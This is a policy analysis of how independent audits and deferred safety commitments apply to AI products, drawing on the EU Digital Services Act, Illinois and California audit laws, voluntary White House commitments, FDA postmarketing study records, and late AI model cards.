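The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses the number of users as a trigger for independent audits. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

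The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

This trigger worked slowly. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 120 million monthly users in the EU, more than two and a half times the threshold, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The Commission took about ten more months to designate it, partly because it wasn't obvious that a chatbot fitted any of the law's categories. It decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" and counts as a search engine because it can search the web, as Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports. The difficulty was foreseeable.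 In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) mention that they had written a paper exploring ways to designate ChatGPT three years earlier.

The audit adds more delay. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) starts the first audited period four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, and requires the auditor to finish the report within a year of that start. For ChatGPT, the report would be due by about January 2028, about 27 months after OpenAI announced the 120 million users. The company then has up to three months to publish it, according to a summary on EUR-Lex. The first audited period also excludes anything before January 2027, such as ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025.

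The trigger also depends on whom the company counts, and companies report their own numbers. OpenAI's latest figure of around 159 million covers users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day, reported roughly 46.6 million users, and a count 4% lower would have put it below the threshold.

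The invented company would wait even longer for a compulsory audit. If the assistant's user count kept doubling every six weeks and all its users lived in the EU, it would reach 45 million users in about week 79, after about 390 million user-weeks of use. Even if the Commission designated it the same day, the audit report might not come until about week 148. Without web access, the assistant might not count as a search engine.

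During a DSA audit, the company must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and testing environments. The auditor must test the company's internal controls, and test further wherever there are reasonable doubts about what the company has presented. Samples must reflect changes to the service during the year, which matters for a product whose underlying model may change several times. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on whether the company met its legal obligations negative.

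But the auditor's criteria start from benchmarks that the company supplies. An auditor who considers a benchmark too low can add a remark and give the verdict "positive with comments". A reader who sees only the overall opinion could easily miss how important that remark is.

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the only US state law on frontier models that requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Whether a company qualifies depends on revenue and computing power.

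The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed law, applies its audit requirement to companies that meet two conditions. The company must have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a developer can't avoid the audit by splitting into subsidiaries.

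Using the previous year's revenue delays the audit. If a developer's 2028 revenue passes $500 million in March of that year, the developer first qualifies in January 2029. Its duty to hire an auditor begins around the start of April 2029, more than a year after it passed the threshold. The engrossed text requires the developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor's report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

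The Illinois auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work as intended. This is an improvement and resembles the step from a Type 1 to a Type 2 report. But a developer could comply perfectly with an undemanding framework and still release a dangerous model.

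California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, unregistered auditors may not carry out audits covered by the law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A companion law, SB 813, requires the same agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. SB 813 doesn't require any company to undergo an audit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

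California's order makes sense if good auditors are scarce, because an audit requirement would then achieve little. Illinois will require audits before California's register has to exist. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects more requirements soon, and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

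Another California bill, SB 1119, would base the audit requirement on who uses the product, with independent audits of companion chatbots' protections for children and teenagers. It had passed the legislature by 9 September. According to the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the audit reports would be confidential. If so, parents choosing a chatbot could not consult them, though the attorney general might be able to.

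### Voluntary commitments since September 2026

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI backed SB 813, AB 1405 and SB 1119. It had already supported the Illinois law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) adds that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, and promises to work with other developers on voluntary standards. The post doesn't commit OpenAI to hiring its own auditor.

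Three days later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not others did, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match it. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

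OpenAI's agreement with four outside organisations is one concrete step. Their work will amount to an audit only if they have stated criteria to judge against and can publish a conclusion that OpenAI dislikes.

An evaluator inside the company has one clear advantage over an annual auditor, because the evaluator can see a model before release and object while the company can still change it. But the evaluator may become less independent over time, since someone who works beside a team for a year will understand its reasons for cutting corners and may start to share them. A company could sensibly use both, with evaluators watching daily decisions and a separate auditor checking, among other things, how the company handled the evaluators' objections.

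### What can stand in for an audit meanwhile

A company can get some outside scrutiny before the full audit is ready. The quickest kind is a narrow security test, in which specialists spend a week or two trying to break into one part of the product. For the assistant, they might try to read another user's conversations or get past the limit on sign-ups. The test doesn't cover what the assistant tells a suicidal user or whether anyone answers an alert at night. Its results can also be outdated by a software change the following week.

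In outside *red-teaming*, external testers attack the whole product, including what it says. They can find harmful replies and leaks that the company's staff didn't think to look for. The result depends heavily on how many attempts the testers make, as Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 showed, so the contract and the report should both state that number. Red-teaming also misses failures that no attacker causes, such as a deleted conversation that stays in a backup or a user who slowly becomes dependent on the assistant.

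An outside expert can also review the company's safety case before launch. A good reviewer would probably notice gaps such as the one involving text pasted from a web page. But the reviewer relies on evidence that the company selected. If someone ran the tests on the wrong version of the model, the safety case may look sound even though its evidence doesn't apply to the product being launched.

Even together, these examinations don't show that the controls keep working month after month. They also don't reduce the risk until somebody acts on the results, so they can't replace the user cap. The company should describe them accurately to its users, for example by saying "A security firm tested our sign-up system in March." The phrase "independently audited" would mislead people if that test was all it meant.

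### A paid auditor who arrives late

Critics of deferred audits can fairly object that the company chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has little reason to be harsh, and that the auditor can change little once the product has launched.

The DSA and the Illinois text both address part of the payment problem by forbidding fees that depend on the audit's result. Under the DSA, an auditor also can't sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years. Under the Illinois text, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other.

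California's legislature weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking such a job within 12 months of completing the audit. The official digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one while the audit is under way.

Even with these rules and a fixed fee, the auditor still hopes to be hired again next year. A company that wants a credible audit can reduce the pressure to please it by having its board hire the auditor for three years, with no right to cancel because of a bad report. It can also let the auditor publish the conclusions without the company's approval. A regulator that assigned auditors would remove more of the pressure, but it would need enough qualified firms to choose from.

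The objection about timing is stronger for some audit findings than for others. After launch, the company can still change a rota, a filter or the assistant's instructions within days. Rebuilding how the memory stores conversations would be much harder once 40,000 people have months of them saved, and the company can't undo a leak. This is a strong reason to have an outsider review the design before launch. The later audit is still useful, because the controls that need months of observation are often the easier ones to fix.

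The company also needs a reason to act on what the auditor finds. Under the DSA, a company whose audit isn't fully positive has one month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or justify not following them. The Illinois auditor can recommend improvements, but the audit clause of the engrossed text doesn't require the developer to adopt them. The assistant's condition is stricter, at least once the company has closed the gap in it, because the number of users stays at 40,000 until the auditor has confirmed the repairs. That limit also gives the company a motive to press for a quick and lenient report, so the board should agree with the auditor before launch on what counts as a severe finding.

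## Are safety commitments deferred past launch kept?

The invented company has deferred four pieces of work. It has promised to fix deletion by day 30, pass the age test before it opens sign-up, hold monthly crisis drills, and get an auditor's report before it passes 40,000 users. Knowing how often companies finish such work on time would help in judging this plan. Nobody seems to track this for AI products, but drug regulators have tracked it in their own field for years.

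### What drug companies finish after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a medicine while questions about it remain open, such as whether it is safe for children. It can then impose a *postmarketing requirement*, a study the company must by law carry out after approval. The company can also agree in writing to a *postmarketing commitment*, a study the law does not require.

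FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* lists 1,636 open requirements for companies as of 30 September 2024, of which 30% had fallen behind their original schedule. Excluding the 616 studies that weren't yet due to start, 48% were behind.

Following all the requirements from a single year is fairer than counting open studies, which makes the record look worse than it is by leaving out the studies companies have finished. The FDA imposed 316 requirements in fiscal year 2018. At least six years later, companies had fulfilled 35% of them, and 24% were delayed. The FDA had released companies from another 20% because the study was no longer feasible or useful, or the company had withdrawn the drug. The rest were still on schedule, since some of these studies have very long deadlines.

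Companies did better on the 100 voluntary commitments from the same year, fulfilling 69%. This doesn't show that voluntary promises work better than legal duties, because a company can decline to promise a study it doesn't expect to finish, while the FDA often has to require difficult ones. The table, calculated from the FDA's counts, shows how much fulfillment rates vary by type of study. It leaves out 18 studies that companies can usually run only during a public health emergency.

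| Type of required study | Open in September 2024 | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in children | 620 | 41% |
| Studies of a serious safety risk | 885 | 25% |
| Trials to confirm that a drug approved early really works | 113 | 17% |

The figure for children is high even though the FDA can extend the deadline for those studies and then counts lateness from the new date. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* covers new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Companies completed fewer than 25% of the required studies in children by the original due date, and less than 60% within ten years of approval. Labels took six years to include a new approval for children when the drug worked for them, and eight years to reflect a finding that it was ineffective or unsafe for them.

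Other counts are more favourable. Maximilian Siebert and colleagues examined 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, of which 59 had received a requirement or commitment at approval. Companies had completed these for nearly nine in ten of the 59 drugs, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. But the analysis covered only 88 safety studies, while the FDA has imposed about 300 requirements a year since 2018. Completing a study is also easier than completing it on time. In South Korea, companies finished 17 of 24 mandatory studies by the regulator's deadline and the other seven ran over by an average of 2.3 years, according to *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea*.

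Drug companies therefore seem to finish most of their deferred safety studies eventually, but they are often late, sometimes by years.

### Confirmatory trials and the 2022 law

*Accelerated approval* is the closest match in medicine to a launch with a deferred item. The FDA approves a drug based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as a longer life. While patients take the drug, the company has to run a *confirmatory trial* to show that the benefit is real.

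Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* reports that in late 2022, 104 drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, which were on average 20 months past their planned completion dates. That average excludes finished trials, so it exaggerates the typical delay. Some companies do finish, and Retevmo, which received accelerated approval for a type of thyroid cancer in 2020, received full approval in 2024. The gene therapy Elevidys went from accelerated to full approval in a year.

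The best evidence on how to speed up these trials comes from the FDA's cancer centre. Full approval came an average of three years after accelerated approval if the confirmatory trial was already running by then, and 4.9 years after if the trial started later, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*.

Part of the difference arises because trials that start earlier usually end earlier. This still benefits patients, who spend less time taking a drug whose benefit hasn't been confirmed. It is harder to account for differences between the companies, because nobody assigned them to start early or late. A company with more money or a more promising drug may be more likely both to start early and to finish quickly. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Says Confirmatory Trials Should Start Before Accelerated Approval* reports that Richard Pazdur,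 then head of the cancer centre, described companies without enough funding that want to "get their foot in the door" with a small study. Such companies might have been slow even with an early start.

For years the FDA could only recommend that companies start trials early. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 lets it require that a trial be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. The agency can also set enrolment targets and milestones, and the Act expanded its power to withdraw approval if a company doesn't conduct the trial with "due diligence", according to FDA Law Blog.

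A company can easily claim that a confirmatory trial is "under way". According to RAPS, the FDA intends to look at the company's progress so far and its plans for running the trial after approval. Premier Research's *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials* describes a drug that was refused accelerated approval in 2024 even though its confirmatory trial had technically begun. The company was still comparing doses and hadn't enrolled anyone in the part of the trial meant to confirm the benefit.

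This refusal shows the FDA is willing to hold a drug back, but it is too early to say whether the law has made trials finish sooner. The comparison of 3 and 4.9 years dates from July 2022, before the law passed. If full approval takes three years even with an early start, most drugs approved in 2024 will still be waiting for it.

The law may also change less than it appears to, because starting confirmatory trials early was already normal among cancer drugs that won full approval. In an analysis of 102 uses of cancer drugs that went from accelerated to full approval between 1992 and 2022, 79% of the confirmatory trials had begun before the accelerated approval, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). The analysis didn't include drugs that never reached full approval, for which the law may matter most.

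### What AI companies promised the White House

Fifteen AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models, protect model weights from theft, and report publicly on capabilities and risks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them, using evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator separately and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

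The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits its other results, in which eleven companies scored zero, three scored 66.7% and none got full marks. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because eight companies got full marks without making models that produce either.

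A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, though it may still have done so. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Wang and colleagues also scored generously in places. For example, they gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

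The 53% isn't comparable to the FDA's completion rates, because the White House commitments had no deadlines and nobody had defined what would fulfil them. The study also doesn't establish whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done so anyway. It does show that more than a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

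### Safety reports that came after the model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House a safety report for each major new model. On 2 April a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A six-page card followed about three weeks after the release. An AI governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

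Google also deferred a detailed technical report, which the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised for when the 2.5 models were generally available. The report appeared in late June, so Google seems to have kept this commitment, and fairly promptly by its own definition of release. The model was still a "preview" on 9 May, so general release came at most about seven weeks before the report.

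The report was about three months late if release means public access, because anyone could use the preview from March. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked the company to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. A promise to publish "at release" therefore does little to constrain a company that hasn't defined release.

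Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists cards for the later flagship models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. It gives the date of each card's latest update, such as 13 October 2026 for Argon, but not the date Google first published the card, so readers can't tell from the page whether a card was ready at launch.

OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch. For GPT-4.1, another 2025 release, it said it wouldn't publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The White House text partly supports this explanation, since it covers only models more powerful than the existing best. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but safety researchers criticised it as too short.

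### OpenAI's Media Manager

In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let writers, photographers and other creators choose whether the company could train its models on their work. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) set a goal of having the tool in place "by 2025" and warned that it would require new research. Media Manager is about copyright more than safety, but it is useful here because OpenAI gave a date.

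OpenAI missed the launch date for its opt-out tool. Its last update came in August 2024, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a TechCrunch report in which a former employee said, "I don't remember anyone working on it." Gülen (2025) reports in *Is OpenAI’s promised copyright protection stalled for good?* that a member of the legal team who had been involved moved to part-time consulting.

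OpenAI doesn't appear to have launched Media Manager since, or to have explained the delay beyond saying that work was continuing. In July 2026, OpenAI's original post still described the tool as in development, but companies rarely revise old announcements, so this is poor evidence that anyone is still working on it.

The missing model cards and Media Manager are well documented because journalists noticed them. A company that quietly finishes a deferred test on time gets no press coverage, so we can't infer from these cases how often AI companies keep their promises.

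### Why deferred work stays unfinished

Stopping a product costs more once it has users and earns money. Suppose each user of the invented assistant brings in $1 a week. Closing it for two weeks to finish a safety item would cost $10,000 with 5,000 users and $160,000 with 80,000. The item itself may cost no more to finish than before, and the company now has more money to pay for it. But as the product grows, a threat to close it until the item is finished can become less believable, and without that threat the safety work has to compete with every new feature.

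In medicine, approval can also make the deferred work harder. The FDA mentions companies that struggle to enrol patients in trials of drugs already on sale, and the Korean studies ran late for the same reason. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that may give them something else. For AI products, launch mostly makes the work easier, because each new user adds evidence about how the product works. A lack of users is therefore a weak excuse for leaving a test unfinished, such as a test of the product's age estimator.

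People also feel less responsible for a deferred commitment when those who made it change jobs. Whoever takes it over may not know why it mattered and may see only an old task that no customer is asking for. Media Manager seems to have been a low priority from the start, so staff turnover was probably not the main reason that commitment wasn't kept.

After three months without a visible incident, a team can come to believe that the deferred item was never very important, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings. But the unfinished item is often what would have revealed the problem. If nobody has tested the age estimator, nobody knows how many children have the adult version, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that few do.

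Companies may also prefer not to know a study's results, because a finished study can lead to a warning on the label or the loss of an approval, while an unfinished one leaves sales unchanged. Labels took two extra years to reflect bad results in children, which would fit this explanation but could also have other causes, such as regulators taking longer over disappointing data. Lateness alone doesn't prove bad faith, and US law excuses a company that can show good cause for a delay.

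### Ways to get the work finished

A company or regulator can counter these pressures with several devices, which have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Device | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the work before launch | US cancer drugs with trials already running got full approval about two years sooner | The company starts only the easy part |
| A user cap that holds until the item is finished | Reasoning only | The company raises the cap anyway |
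| Permission that lapses by default | Reasoning only, though some drug regulators use time limits | Renewal becomes routine |
| Published dates | They reveal missed deadlines, but nobody has shown that they speed up the work | The date passes and nothing happens |
| Penalties | Unclear, since many US drug studies run late despite them | The regulator grants more time instead |

Starting the deferred work before launch has the best support, although the cancer data can't prove that the early start caused the faster approval. An early start also makes sense because the company has already assigned people and spent money by launch day. The company has to define "started" strictly, as the FDA did when it refused the drug in 2024. For the age test, a written plan shouldn't count as a start. The company could instead require parental consent and an appointment for each of the first 200 teenage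 volunteers.

No source measures how well user caps work, but the reasoning for them is strong. A cap limits the company's growth while the safety work is delayed, which gives the people who want to expand a reason to help finish it. It also stays in place without anyone having to make a decision on the day the deadline passes. A cap fails if the company can raise it without meeting a stated condition, and Anthropic published no threshold for widening access to its browser extension.

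Time-limited permission works similarly, because it ends unless someone extends it. FDA's *Project Confirm* page notes that some other countries build time limits into their versions of accelerated approval, but it doesn't report whether companies there finish sooner. The Korean studies give a reason for caution about any time limit, because the regulator agreed to extend the period without a penalty in all seven late cases. A launch waiver has the same weakness if managers keep renewing it.

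Publishing a deadline helps mostly by making it clear when a company is late. Anyone could see that OpenAI had missed its date for Media Manager. Critics and Google could argue about whether Google's technical report was late, because the company had given no date for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done about each part. But companies don't always file even compulsory reports. Drug companies failed to send the FDA 13% of the 750 status reports due in fiscal year 2024.

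The effect of penalties is hard to assess because regulators impose them on the studies that matter most, which may also be the hardest. The FDA got its main enforcement powers over late safety studies in 2007. It first used them in a warning letter to Merck, whose rodent studies of two diabetes drugs were 20 months behind schedule, according to Pink Sheet's *Post-Marketing Progress*. In 2024, 25% of open safety studies under the same law were behind schedule. These figures don't show whether the share would have been higher without the penalties.

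The invented company should plan for at least one late item. If each of its four deferred items had a 71% chance of finishing on time, as in the Korean studies, and the items were independent, all four would be on time only about 25% of the time. Medical studies are a poor guide to the exact chance, but even at 90% per item, the company would miss at least one deadline about a third of the time, so what happens after a missed deadline matters as much as the deadline itself.

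### How far the drug record applies to AI

The FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale, agrees on a schedule for the remaining studies, counts the late ones and can withdraw its approval. Drug companies will also need its approval for their next product, which gives them a reason to keep even their voluntary commitments. The White House AI commitments had none of these mechanisms. If drug companies are often late even though a regulator can take their products off the market, it is reasonable to expect AI companies to do no better without that threat.

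The strongest objection to this comparison is that the work is different. A trial may have to find hundreds of sick children and follow them for years, while a company can write a model card in a few weeks and fix a deletion fault in a month. Much of the delay in medicine comes from difficulties that AI companies don't have, so the FDA's figures can't be used to predict how late a deferred AI item will be. For the same reason, an AI company that is equally late has a weaker excuse.

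Short delays can also matter more for AI than for drugs, because developers replace their models quickly. Google had a model card for Gemini 3 Pro by 18 November 2025, about eight months after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The detailed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing for roughly the first three of those months. A drug usually stays on the market for many years, so a study that arrives three months late is still useful for most of that time.

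The FDA's power to withdraw approval is also less effective in practice, because withdrawing a drug may take it away from patients who have no alternative. The agency therefore has good reasons to hesitate, and companies know this. An AI company can choose a much milder response to a missed deadline, such as closing sign-up or turning off one feature. Existing users would keep most of what they had, so the company is more likely to carry it out.

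California's frontier-model law makes the comparison somewhat closer, because a deferred commitment becomes a legal duty if a large developer includes it in its published framework. But regulators can't find out how often developers keep these commitments unless somebody records each one with its due date. The FDA can publish its figures because companies must report on every open study each year. An AI company could publish the same kind of list without waiting for a law, showing the original due date for each commitment and any later date.
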